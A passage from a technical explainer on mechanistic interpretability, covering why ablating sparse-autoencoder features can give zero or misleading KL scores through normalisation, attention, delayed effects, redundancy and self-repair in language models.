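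The output-relevant subspace is the set of directions along which a small change alters the output distribution, and $G$ defines it at a given layer and context. It consists of the first two coordinates in the toy model, but has no sharp boundary in a real model. Wang and colleagues note that a prediction usually concentrates on a few plausible tokens, so most of the covariance lies in relatively few dimensions. Picozzi measured sensitivity at the final layer of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found it roughly inversely proportional to rank from the 2nd most sensitive direction to the 80th. The 80th direction therefore has about a fortieth of the sensitivity of the 2nd, and a write along it has to be about six times as long to produce the same KL.

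These differences are large enough to matter in practice. In one experiment, Picozzi moved models towards a chosen objective either by following the ordinary gradient or by correcting each step with $G$. For the same change in the objective, the ordinary steps produced between 11 and 127 times as much total KL as the corrected steps in 72 comparisons.

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) applies the same idea to whole inputs. Language models received numerical readings from motion sensors and a user's contradictory claim about what the user was doing, and they sided with the user in 89 to 100 percent of cases. The readings did change the models' final residual stream, but almost all of that change lay outside the directions relevant to the answer. The measure of how much reached those directions was only about 0.03 to 0.08. Injecting vectors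 along directions chosen from this analysis reversed 80.2 percent of the wrong answers, while random vectors reversed fewer than 0.4 percent. The models were choosing among four answers, so a change irrelevant to that choice could still have altered the probabilities of other words. The experiment did not involve sparse features, but it shows that a model can represent information in directions that hardly affect its answer.

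### Exactly zero and nearly zero

In the toy model, the zeros are exact and hold for writes of any size, because everything after the feature is linear except the softmax. Trained models rarely meet these conditions. GPT-2 small has 50,257 unembedding rows, and a direction with no effect on the softmax would need the same dot product with all of them. The architecture guarantees no effect only for a few directions that normalisation removes. A feature's effect through the unembedding may be small, but it will usually not be exactly zero.

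Wang and colleagues describe $G$ as rank-deficient, which means that some directions have no effect in the formula. Picozzi distinguishes three cases that can look alike in a computation: the matrix may have directions of exactly zero sensitivity, directions whose sensitivity is too small to distinguish numerically from zero, or simply very uneven sensitivities. The difference matters for a strong feature because the formula multiplies sensitivity by the squared activation. The tilted feature in the toy model has a sensitivity, $d^\top G\,d$, of only 0.00015, but an activation of 40 multiplies that by 1,600.

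Even an exact zero in $G$ guarantees only that small changes have no effect. Ablation removes the feature's whole write, which may be large enough to change how later layers respond. Suppose a later ReLU neuron receives +5 from the rest of the residual stream and −8 from the feature, for a total of −3. Its output is zero and stays zero if the feature's activation changes slightly, so the neuron contributes nothing to the Jacobian. Ablating the feature raises the neuron's input to 5 and makes it fire, an effect the formula misses.

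The softmax can cause a similar error on its own. Suppose one feature writes the entire value of 4 in coordinate 1 of the toy model, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.965. The formula predicts a KL of 0.27, but removing the feature gives 0.92. The formula underestimates the KL because it uses the covariance at the original, confident prediction. The ablation moves the model to an evenly divided prediction, and near that point a given change in the logits has a much larger effect.

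A low value of $d^\top G\,d$ is therefore good evidence that a feature has little effect when its write is small, but confirming this for a large write requires running the ablation. The result also applies only to the contexts tested, since both the Jacobian and the covariance vary between texts.

### Why gradients of the KL are zero

In attribution patching, researchers compute the gradient of an output measure once, then multiply it by the planned change in each activation, so they don't need a separate run for each feature. Elimadi ranked features this way before ablating them to obtain their KL values.

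*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains why the gradient method fails for KL. Before any ablation, the KL is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero. The method multiplies this gradient by the change in a feature's activation, which gives zero for every feature. In the toy model, attribution patching would give the feature with a KL of 0.123 the same score as the two features with no effect. The paper instead used task-specific measures, which do not have a minimum at the unablated model.

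The derivation of the quadratic formula contains the same cancellation. The first-order part, which is the mean change in the logits, appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the variance remains, and it depends on the square of the write.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the part that a first-order estimate leaves out. For a change $\delta$ in an activation and an output measure with gradient $g$, they write the true effect as

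$$\Delta = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

The Hessian $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes, and the remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of $\delta$. For a measure such as logit difference, the second term is a correction, which Zhang and Wang propose calculating only for components where it is large relative to the first term. With KL, the first term is always zero, so their method would calculate the correction for every feature. The Hessian of the KL at the unablated model is exactly $G$, so the corrected estimate would be the quadratic formula.

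Calculating the correction takes one forward and two backward passes for each component. Ablating a feature takes a single forward pass through the later layers, so the correction saves nothing when the goal is a KL score. A researcher can do better by using the identity

$$d^\top G\,d = \sum_v p(v)\,(g_v\cdot d)^2$$

where $g_v$ is the gradient of token $v$'s log probability with respect to the residual stream. These gradients average to zero under $p$, but their squares do not. If a researcher draws a few dozen tokens from the model's prediction and computes $g_v$ for each, the same gradients give an estimate for every feature at that position. Picozzi uses a related shortcut that keeps only the most probable tokens. It loses some accuracy because predictions often have long tails: in his measurements, the 512 most probable tokens held an average of 90 percent of the probability.

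These estimates have the same problems with large writes as the formula. Zhang and Wang partly solve this by dividing the change into $K$ equal steps and recalculating the gradient and Hessian at each one. This reduces their bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$ but takes $K$ times as much computation. With KL, the first-order term is zero only at the starting point, so the later steps would include it.

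### The formula against measured ablations

The quadratic formula would be of little use in practice if ordinary feature writes were too large for it to be accurate. Picozzi tested this at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, using a sparse autoencoder that keeps the 32 largest activations on each token. He chose features on one set of texts and ablated them on another. For each of the 303 feature-context combinations mentioned earlier, he compared the measured KL with two predictions.

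The quadratic formula ranked the ablations almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.997, compared with 0.896 for activation alone. The formula's high correlation suggests that these writes were small enough for it to order them correctly. Its predicted sizes could still be wrong, because rank correlation measures only order. The result also comes from one layer of one model.

The second figure supports using activation as a guide. In this sample, features that fired more strongly usually had larger effects when ablated, so activation alone could have ranked the effects well, without any knowledge of the features' directions. The formula helps explain this because it contains the squared activation, so activations will largely determine the order if they vary much more than sensitivities do. Several of the 303 combinations also involve the same feature in different contexts. Its decoder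 direction is the same in all of them, which makes activation a better guide than it would be across 303 different features.

Even with a correlation this high, some strongly firing features can have no effect. Suppose activation ranked all 303 ablations correctly, except that the five with the highest activations had the smallest effects. The rank correlation would still be 0.90. Yet these five would be the most misleading exceptions, because features get their labels from their highest activations.

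Picozzi also used these ablations to test attribution patching on a measure where its gradient is not zero. He selected a set of tokens for each feature and measured the share of the total change in probability that fell on them. Attribution patching had a rank correlation of 0.506 with that share. A score that divides the squared effect on the selected tokens by the effect on the whole distribution, as measured by $G$, reached 0.935. Attribution patching was better at predicting the size of the effect on the objective. The gradient can show that a feature affects the chosen tokens, but $G$ is needed to tell whether the feature mostly affects those tokens or changes the whole distribution.

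### Measuring how much of a direction goes unread

Researchers can also look for unread directions in the model's weights, without running any ablations. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, used this approach to explain massive activations, which are a few coordinates of the residual stream with values far above the rest. These values persist through most of a model's layers, although any later sublayer could in principle subtract them. They propose that later sublayers hardly read these coordinates but continue to write to them.

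One of their measures is called null occupancy. Take a matrix $A$ that a sublayer uses to read the residual stream. The eigenvectors of $A^\top A$ are a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the squared length of the matrix's response to one unit along that direction. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues treat a direction as approximately unread if it meets two conditions:

- its eigenvalue is at most 1 percent of the largest one
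- its eigenvalue and all the smaller ones together make up at most 1 percent of the total

If $P$ projects a vector onto the space of all such directions, the null occupancy of a direction $d$ is

$$\eta(d) = \frac{\lVert P d\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means the direction lies entirely in the unread space, and 0 means it lies entirely outside that space. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculated this value for individual coordinates, but the formula works equally well for a feature's decoder direction.

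They trained three Llama-style models and one Qwen3-style model, with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters. Each had between 5 and 10 massive coordinates, with peak values from 280 to 3,920. For the matrices that the MLP sublayers use to read the stream, the median occupancy of these coordinates was between 0.79 and 0.89, and nearly every massive coordinate scored above nearly every ordinary one. The matrices that attention uses to read the stream usually showed the same separation. For the matrices that the sublayers use to write to the stream, scores were close to 0.5, and massive coordinates tended to score slightly lower than the others.

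The researchers also trained versions of the 1.28-billion-parameter model with one of the reading matrices forced to respond equally to every direction. By the definition above, such a matrix has no unread space, so its occupancy should be 0, but they report 0.50. The published scores therefore seem to be on a different scale, with 0.5 as the neutral value. The comparison between massive and ordinary coordinates does not depend on the scale.

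Measuring a single matrix isn't enough, as those altered models also show. When the researchers forced one of the attention matrices to read every direction, massive activations remained almost as large, and the other reading matrices still read little from them. When the researchers did the same to the MLP's reading matrices, the largest activation fell from about 2,270 to 681, but attention still read little from the massive coordinates. One sublayer may read almost nothing from a direction that the next sublayer reads fully. To conclude that a feature has no route to the output, a researcher would have to check every later matrix that reads the stream, including the unembedding.

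Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not measure how the output changes when these coordinates are removed, and null occupancy cannot replace that measurement because it depends only on a write's direction, not its length. In the toy model, the unread space consists of coordinates 3 and 4, and the tilted feature has a null occupancy of 0.9994, so only 0.06 percent of its squared length lies in a direction that affects the prediction. At an activation of 40, that is enough to give it the same KL as a feature that writes one unit onto coordinate 1.

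## Writes that the output layer ignores but other parts of the model read

In the toy model, a write orthogonal to every unembedding row had no effect because only the unembedding used the residual stream. In a trained model, a feature that writes in such a direction can still change the output, because other components also use the stream. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each sublayer and before the unembedding. Attention heads in later layers use the stream to compute which positions to draw on, and through them a write at one token can affect the predictions at later tokens.

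### Normalisation

Before the unembedding, most language models divide the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. In root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm), the divisor for a stream with $n$ entries is

$$r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}$$

LayerNorm, the older version that GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that researchers can fold the subtraction and the learned weights into neighbouring matrices, but not the division, because the divisor depends on the whole stream. Every write therefore affects how much the model shrinks every other write.

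Suppose the toy model gains RMSNorm and its residual stream is (1, 0, 40, 0). The unembedding still has a zero in the third position of every row. Removing the write of 40 now has this effect:

| | Divisor | Logits of "cat", "dog", "fish" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the write of 40 | 20.0 | 0.05, 0, 0 | 0.345 |
| Without it | 0.5 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 |

Removing the strong feature's write gives a KL of about 0.45 nats, although the output layer ignores that write. Through normalisation, the write had been shrinking every logit by a factor of 40, which made the prediction almost even. Removing the weak feature's write of 1 on coordinate 1, the only part of the stream that favours "cat", gives a KL of 0.0003 nats. Without normalisation, only the weak feature had an effect.

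The quadratic formula predicts a KL of 0.0003 for removing all 40 units, less than a thousandth of the true value. Its Jacobian includes the normalisation step, but a slight change in the large write barely changes the logits at the unablated state.

An unread write has to be long to have much effect in this way. A write perpendicular to the rest of the stream raises the divisor by only 0.5 percent if it is a tenth as long as the rest, and by 41 percent if it is equally long. Removing the write multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which changes the model's confidence but not its most likely token. In the toy model, removing it lowers the entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads over the tokens, from 1.10 to 0.67 nats.

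### Entropy neurons

Researchers found this mechanism in individual neurons before they looked for it in sparse features. Like a feature, an MLP neuron has an activation and a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found final-layer neurons with unusually long output vectors that the unembedding mapped almost to zero. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them presumably helps the model.

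Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out what these "entropy neurons" do. They began with the singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding, which measure how strongly it responds along each of 768 perpendicular directions. Sorted from largest to smallest, the values drop close to zero after about the 755th. Stolfo and colleagues call the directions with near-zero values an effective null space. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space, even though it makes up less than 2 percent of the dimensions.

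To isolate the effect through normalisation, they ablated each neuron twice, replacing its activation with its average both times. In one run, LayerNorm computed a new divisor from the altered stream. In the other, they held the divisor at its original value. If $x$ is the final residual stream, $x'$ the stream after ablation, $\sigma$ the divisor and $L$ the loss, the two measures are, leaving out the subtraction of the mean and the learned weights,

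$$\text{total} = \mathbb{E}\left|L\!\left(\tfrac{x}{\sigma(x)}\right) - L\!\left(\tfrac{x'}{\sigma(x')}\right)\right|, \qquad \text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left|L\!\left(\tfrac{x}{\sigma(x)}\right) - L\!\left(\tfrac{x'}{\sigma(x)}\right)\right|$$

The share of the effect that depends on the change in the divisor is $1 - \text{direct}/\text{total}$. For the write of 40 in the toy model, this share would be 1.

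Stolfo and colleagues ran this test on 25,600 tokens of web text. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of the total. Across the final layer, the neurons that wrote most into the effective null space also had the largest share of their effect through LayerNorm. The same pattern appeared in LLaMA2 7B, where the researchers treated the 40 directions with the smallest singular values, about 1 percent of the total, as the null space. They found broadly consistent results in models from the Pythia, Phi and Gemma families.

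The comparison works equally well with KL in place of loss. A researcher ablates the feature and computes the KL twice, once with the normalisation divisor free to change and once with it frozen. If the KL is well above zero in the first run and near zero in the second, the feature acts through normalisation.

One GPT-2 neuron, number 2378 in the final layer, shows why a model might use such a mechanism. It slightly raises the loss where the model is right but prevents very large losses where the model is confidently wrong. Checking only which words the neuron favours would reveal almost nothing. The neuron's effect is strongest on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which made it much more confident on the second pass. When they capped the neuron's activation during the copy at its average from the first pass, the entropy of the predictions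 fell by up to 70 percent. Attention heads that detect repetition partly control the neuron, and disabling one of them substantially lowered its activation.

Baroni and colleagues tested the divisor's role by replacing each LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a version that divides by a constant, training the model briefly after each replacement. The entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models, as expected if they act through the divisor. The change raised the loss only slightly, by about 0.03 in GPT-2 XL. The mechanism therefore seems useful but not essential, although the extra training may have let the models compensate for its absence.

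Baroni and colleagues also measured how much a frozen divisor distorts estimates for larger components. They removed each attention head's output from the final residual stream of the original GPT-2 small and compared the change in the correct token's logit with an estimate that kept the old divisor. The average error was 49 percent of the average true effect, and zero in the model without LayerNorm. Some of this error may be harmless, because a change of divisor can shift all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax output. Even so, an estimate with this much error is weak evidence that a component is inert.

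Entropy neurons may do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons switched the model from one source to the other more often than ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons did. Rescaling the logits can't change which token ranks first, so if the model always chose its most likely token, the ablations must also have had some direct effect on the logits. This is possible because the effective null space is only approximately null.

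### Sparse features in the same directions

These directions hold a large share of the residual stream's length, so a sparse autoencoder should learn features for them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found a small group of such features in an autoencoder at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer. They took the ten directions to which the unembedding responds least and measured how much of each feature's encoder vector lay in them. For 99.6 percent of features, the value was below 0.2. Three quarters of the rest fired on more than a tenth of tokens, which is very often for a sparse feature, and these made up 40 percent of all features that fired that often.

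These features are hard to interpret by the usual methods. The texts that activate them have no obvious theme, and their decoder directions mostly favour tokens that the model rarely saw in training. Sun and colleagues therefore ablated them, replacing the residual stream's component along each feature's decoder direction with a constant, and measured the change in output entropy. Some of the features had much larger effects than a group of 50 random ones. The strongest feature's effect shrank considerably when the researchers froze the RMSNorm divisor, so this feature appears to work the same way as the entropy neurons.

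This ablation is a form of projection, so it measures the importance of the direction, not of the feature alone. Sun and colleagues also selected features by their encoder vectors instead of their decoder directions. This probably makes little difference because the two are closely aligned in the Gemma 2 autoencoders.

Other features in the group hardly changed the entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them track an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that attention heads attend to when no other token is relevant. If so, earlier parts of the model read the signal, but no parts that read it remain by the last layer. Ablating a feature that tracks the same signal several layers earlier might give a very different result.

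### Attention

An attention head computes three vectors from the normalised stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to and including $t$, which gives the score

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $m$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax turns the scores for position $t$ into weights that sum to 1, called an attention row. The head then adds a mixture of the values to the stream at $t$, in proportion to these weights.

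Because the query is the stream multiplied by a matrix $W_Q$, a feature that fires at $t$ contributes $z\,W_Q d$ to it. Leaving normalisation aside, ablating the feature changes the score for each position $s$ by

$$-\,\frac{z\,(W_Q d)\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

As with logits, only the differences between attention scores matter. The feature also contributes to the key and value at its own position, which affects what later positions attend to and what they copy. None of this involves the unembedding, so a direction that the unembedding ignores can still have a large effect on the query through $W_Q$.

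Liu and Deng used the weights alone to predict which features steer attention. They treated every feature's decoder direction as a possible query and a possible key for each head in the next layer, and simulated the attention each would give to all the others. A "query specialist" places more than 95 percent of its attention on ten features in at least one head. Of the features they examined, 54 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 10 percent in Llama 3.1 8B were query specialists.

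They then ablated up to 100 specialists at each of 18 layers across the two models. Each specialist had a matched control, a non-specialist that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length. They measured the KL divergence between attention rows with and without the feature, in the head where the weights predicted the strongest effect. Depending on the layer, the median divergence was 0.010 to 0.246 for specialists and 0.00004 to 0.0017 for controls.

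If a head divides its attention evenly between two tokens, a KL of 0.010 corresponds to ablation shifting the split to 57–43, and a KL of 0.246 to about 81–19. The highest control value corresponds to 53–47.

At every layer, the specialist had the larger effect in at least 93 percent of pairs, but the size of the gap is less certain. The experiment matched controls to specialists by the length of their decoder directions but not by activation. Each specialist was tested on the text that activated it most, where its control may have fired only weakly. For small changes, this KL grows with the square of the activation, so a specialist that fired ten times as strongly would have about a hundred times the effect even if the head responded equally to both directions. Typical ratios between the specialist's effect and the control's were near 100. Choosing the head in advance also favours the specialists,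 because a control might have its main effect in another head.

These KL divergences are over attention, not output tokens. A head's attention can change without affecting the prediction if it shifts between positions with nearly identical value vectors, or if the head writes its result to the residual stream in a direction that no later component reads. The experiment shows that these features change the next layer's computation, but a researcher would have to compute the output KL to tell whether that changes the prediction.

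A second group of features acts through keys. Liu and Deng classed a feature as a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attended to it most gave it more than 25 percent of their attention on average. Only 6 percent of features in Gemma 2 9B qualified, and fewer than 1 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. A key hub affects later positions, so they kept the rest of the text and measured how much those positions attended to the token where the feature fired. Ablating a hub typically changed this attention by 0.001 to 0.003 on average, and the hub had a larger effect than its control in 88 to 98 percent of pairs.

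The changes are small partly because they are averages over 50 to 80 later positions, and the token may be irrelevant to most of them. A mean change of 0.002 over 60 positions could come from a single position whose attention to the token falls by 0.12.

Both tests cover only the next layer. Liu and Deng note that a feature's write may stay in the residual stream until a head several layers later uses it, and their method would miss such a feature. They also found that in the Gemma 2 models, features whose decoder directions favoured a coherent set of words tended to take less part in attention than the rest. A feature that looks meaningless when projected onto the vocabulary may therefore act through attention. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, however, features tied to particular input words could take more part in attention than the others.

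### Later positions

During training, the loss at each position sends a signal back through attention to earlier positions, which rewards the model for storing information there that later predictions can use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this pre-caching, a term they take from earlier work. They distinguish it from direct learning, which improves the immediate prediction, and from circuit sharing, in which a model computes a feature everywhere because it uses the same weights at every position.

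One experiment demonstrated pre-caching on a small artificial task. Each sequence began with ten random tokens and continued with ten drawn from whichever tokens had most often followed the token "A". To solve the task, a model has to record during the random part which tokens come right after an "A". This record can't help predict the next token in that part, because that token is random. Two-layer transformers learned the task under normal training, but failed when the training signal from later positions was blocked from reaching earlier ones.

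In a trained model, ablation can measure how much of a feature's effect comes later. If $D_j$ is the KL between the predictions for token $j$ with and without the feature, and the ablation takes place at position $i$, Rofin and colleagues compute

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} D_j}{D_{i+1}}$$

$Q$ is the total effect on later predictions divided by the effect on the immediate prediction. They calculated it for the features of an autoencoder at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they collected varied texts that activated it strongly, ablated it at the token where it fired most, and followed the predictions over the next ten tokens.

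A small effect can still have a high $Q$. $Q$ is 10 whether the delayed total and immediate KL are 1 and 0.1 nats or 0.001 and 0.0001 nats. Because the numerator adds up about ten predictions, a $Q$ of 1 means that later predictions changed, on average, about a tenth as much as the immediate one. Rofin and colleagues averaged $Q$ over texts, so one text with a tiny immediate KL can dominate a feature's result. Reports of $Q$ should therefore include the immediate and delayed KL.

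The ratio $Q$ varied most among features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text. Rofin and colleagues described the spread with a log-normal distribution, in which one standard deviation was a factor of about 5.1 for these features and 3.4 for the others. A plausible reason is that code often requires a model to track something, such as an open bracket, long before it affects a prediction. A language model grouped the features by sorting their automatically generated labels into topics, so the grouping depends on the text where features fire.

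A feature with a delayed effect does not necessarily predict later words. Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map on the layer-15 stream to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead, then checked which features lay close to the directions the map used. Features with a higher $Q$ tended to lie further from those directions. Such features seem to store information that later positions use, without encoding which tokens will come.

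Before this analysis, Rofin and colleagues removed features whose ablation KL, summed over the following tokens and averaged over texts, was below 0.05 nats. This removed 1,819 of 16,384 features, about 11 percent, and left 14,565. Falling below the threshold doesn't show that a feature is inert. A feature whose ablation produced a KL of 0.004 nats at each of ten tokens would total 0.04 and be removed, although 0.004 is about four times the median ablation KL that Elimadi measured in GPT-2 small. A feature with a total of 0.4 on one text in ten and no effect on the rest would also be removed.

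The filter's formula also skips the next-token prediction and counts only later ones. Taken literally, it would exclude a feature that strongly changed that prediction but none after it. The accompanying description refers to effects on any of the tokens, so the formula may have an indexing error.

Some of the features that passed may have no effect of their own. Rofin and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and don't describe adding the reconstruction error back, so that error could put a feature with no effect over the threshold. The 14,565 is therefore a count of ablations that changed the output by more than a chosen threshold, and the number of features that affect the output could be higher or lower.

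### Which check to use

The right check depends on what a researcher wants to know about a feature.

| Question | Check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Which words does the write favour directly? | Projection onto the unembedding | Normalisation and all later sublayers |
| Does the feature change the prediction where it fires? | KL at the same position | Keys and values that later positions use |
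| Does the feature change predictions further on? | KL over later tokens | Effects beyond the end of the text |

A feature's layer determines how many of these checks it needs. After the last attention sublayer, information can't move between positions, so on a fixed text the same-position KL captures a feature's whole effect. This applies to the entropy neurons and to the layer-25 features in Gemma 2 2B. For a feature in the middle of the model, a same-position KL of zero does not rule out an effect on later predictions. If the text continues past the feature, the ablated run already produces those predictions, so the extra check takes little compute beyond processing the later tokens.

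Projection is the only one of these checks that doesn't require running the model, so it is useful for sorting thousands of features. When a feature projects strongly onto a few related words, those words are worth testing first. We can't infer much from a weak projection about whether a feature matters, especially when the feature's write makes up a large part of the residual stream.

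## Zero scores that have other causes

A feature's KL-ablation score is zero if no later component responds to the direction it writes in, however strongly the feature fires. But a zero or near-zero score doesn't establish that no later component responds. The feature may not have fired on the test text. Another feature may have had the same effect, or later components may have compensated for the removal. The researcher may also have chosen texts or a measure that could not reveal the effect.

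### The feature never fired

Ablating a feature subtracts its contribution, so it changes nothing where the feature's activation is already zero. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found many zero scores of this kind in a model small enough that the right answers are known. The model compresses 32 input variables into 8 dimensions and then reconstructs them. During training, it dropped the 10 least important variables and gave each of the other 22 a direction in the 8 dimensions.

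Bal trained sparse autoencoders with 128 features on this space. For each of the 22 variables, Bal found the feature whose decoder direction was closest to the variable's own, ignoring sign. Bal then switched on one variable at a time, ablated its matched feature, and divided the fall in that variable's output by the average change in the other variables' outputs. Like a KL divergence, this ratio, called the ablation specificity, must be zero if the ablation changes nothing.

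In a deliberately poor autoencoder, the ratio was exactly zero for 17 of the 22 matched features. None of the 17 fired on any of 500 inputs that contained its variable. One of them had a cosine of 0.92 with its variable's direction, above Bal's 0.90 threshold for a successful match.

Bal's abstract overstates this result by reporting it as up to 77 percent of the features that pass the 0.90 threshold. Autoencoders with these settings had found matches that passed the threshold for only about 11 percent of the variables, so most of the 17 must have fallen below it. A fairer rate comes from a later run with stricter numerical settings, in which 3 of 18 successful matches never fired in the poor autoencoder and 2 of 22 never fired in a good one. The jump to 18 successful matches suggests that these counts depend heavily on the training run.

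A feature whose decoder direction is well aligned can still fail to fire, because the encoder determines when it activates. The poor autoencoder keeps only the 13 largest activations on each input, so it drops a feature when 13 others activate more strongly. One feature was so close to this cut-off that it counted as an inert match on a Windows build of the software but not on a Linux build.

The other mechanism affected the good autoencoder too. The toy model stored some pairs of variables in opposite directions along the same line, and the autoencoder learned a single feature for each line. Because the encoder passes only positive values, such a feature fires for one variable of the pair and never for the other. One such feature fired on every input containing variable 1, with an ablation specificity of 535. It never fired for variable 8, although the absolute cosine similarity between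 its direction and that variable's was 0.9997.

Bal calls this feature read-inert for variable 8 because the encoder never responds to the variable, so ablation shows no effect. A feature is write-inert if pushing the model along its decoder direction does not move the variable. The feature in this example is not write-inert, because when Bal forced its activation to a negative value, variable 8's output rose 310 times as much as the others moved on average. Across both autoencoders, five such matches had steering specificities between 143 and 310 and ablation specificities of exactly zero.

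Only write-inertness resembles an unread write, and a researcher who saw only the five zeros could easily mistake one for the other. The steering results are also limited. The encoder can't produce a negative activation, so these results show how the model would respond to a write that the feature never makes.

Bal also tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, each defined by a set of prompts. With the match threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those features never fired. Seven features are too few to estimate a rate for language models.

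The test for this cause takes one pass through the encoder. Over $N$ inputs on which the feature should be active, the researcher computes

$$\text{fired fraction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|z_i(x_n)| > \varepsilon\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the activation exceeds a small threshold $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. If the fraction is zero, the ablation score carries no information about the feature's write. On ordinary text, silence on $N$ independent tokens puts the firing rate below about $3/N$ with 95 percent confidence. A feature that stays silent on 500 tokens could therefore still fire on one token in 200. Searching for text that activates the feature is usually quicker than enlarging a random sample, and the passages behind its label are a good place to start.

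### Another feature has the same effect

Suppose two features each add 5 to the logit of one token, and its two rivals have logits of 0.

| Features removed | Logits | Probability of the first token | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Either one | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987 | 0.013 |
| Both | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 1.10 |

The prediction depends entirely on these two features, yet removing either one hardly changes it. With small writes, removing two identical features gives about four times the KL of removing one. Here it gives about 85 times as much because the softmax is saturated. Once a token's logit is far above the others, adding another 5 to it barely raises the token's probability. A third such feature would make the problem worse, since removing one would give a KL below 0.0001 and removing two would give only 0.013.

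A cut-off such as the 0.05 that Rofin and colleagues used would exclude both features.

This kind of redundancy is visible in the logits. Removing either feature lowers the first token's lead from 10 to 5, and removing one of three features lowers it from 15 to 10. Redundancy earlier in the model is harder to detect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two neurons that feed a third, where either one alone could push the third close to its maximum. Removing one of them barely changes the third neuron, and so barely changes the logits.

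Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes that would each have been enough alone. In a standard example that Mueller takes from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. A test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause, because the bottle shatters each time. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated exact overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component still has a small effect of its own.

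An autoencoder can also create redundancy that the model does not have. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* allows that one feature in an autoencoder may correspond to several in another trained on the same layer from a different random seed. If training splits one feature into $n$ equal parts that fire together, each part makes $1/n$ of the original write. If that write is small, each part scores only $1/n^2$ of what the whole feature would, or a hundredth if there are ten parts.

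The test is to ablate related features together. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports such an experiment on tasks that a model must infer from its prompt. The researchers removed a selected set of features at the last position of the prompt. As a control, they removed the same number of other features with similar firing rates and average activations. Removing the selected set lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. Without the matched controls, the larger drops could have reflected the number and strength of the writes removed.

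### Later components compensate

Removing part of a model changes the input to later components, which may change their output. If that change compensates for the removal, an effect called self-repair, the ablation score understates what the removed part was doing.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the token the model had ranked first. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more than before. Late MLP sublayers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less.

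Across 1,209 factual prompts, these two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model. A KL score would understate the effect even more. If every logit change from a small write shrank to 30 percent of its size, the KL would fall to about 9 percent of its original value, because KL is roughly proportional to the square of small logit changes.

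Kevin Wang and colleagues had already reported "backup heads" in GPT-2 small in 2022. They suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only explanation.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect in the GPT-2 heads in more detail. On the name task that Elimadi also used, three attention heads help write the right name to the output. The right name's logit normally exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57. Removing all three heads reduced that gap only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately.

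To check that the backups had compensated for the three heads, Gong and colleagues removed the heads again but held the backups at their original outputs. This reduced the lead by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so other parts of the model may have compensated in turn.

A backup that is completely dormant in the intact model poses a harder problem. Gong and colleagues prove that it can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that never matters. No score computed one component at a time in the intact model can separate the two. They instead compute, for each candidate $u$ and each set $S$ of removed components,

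$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed from the intact model})$$

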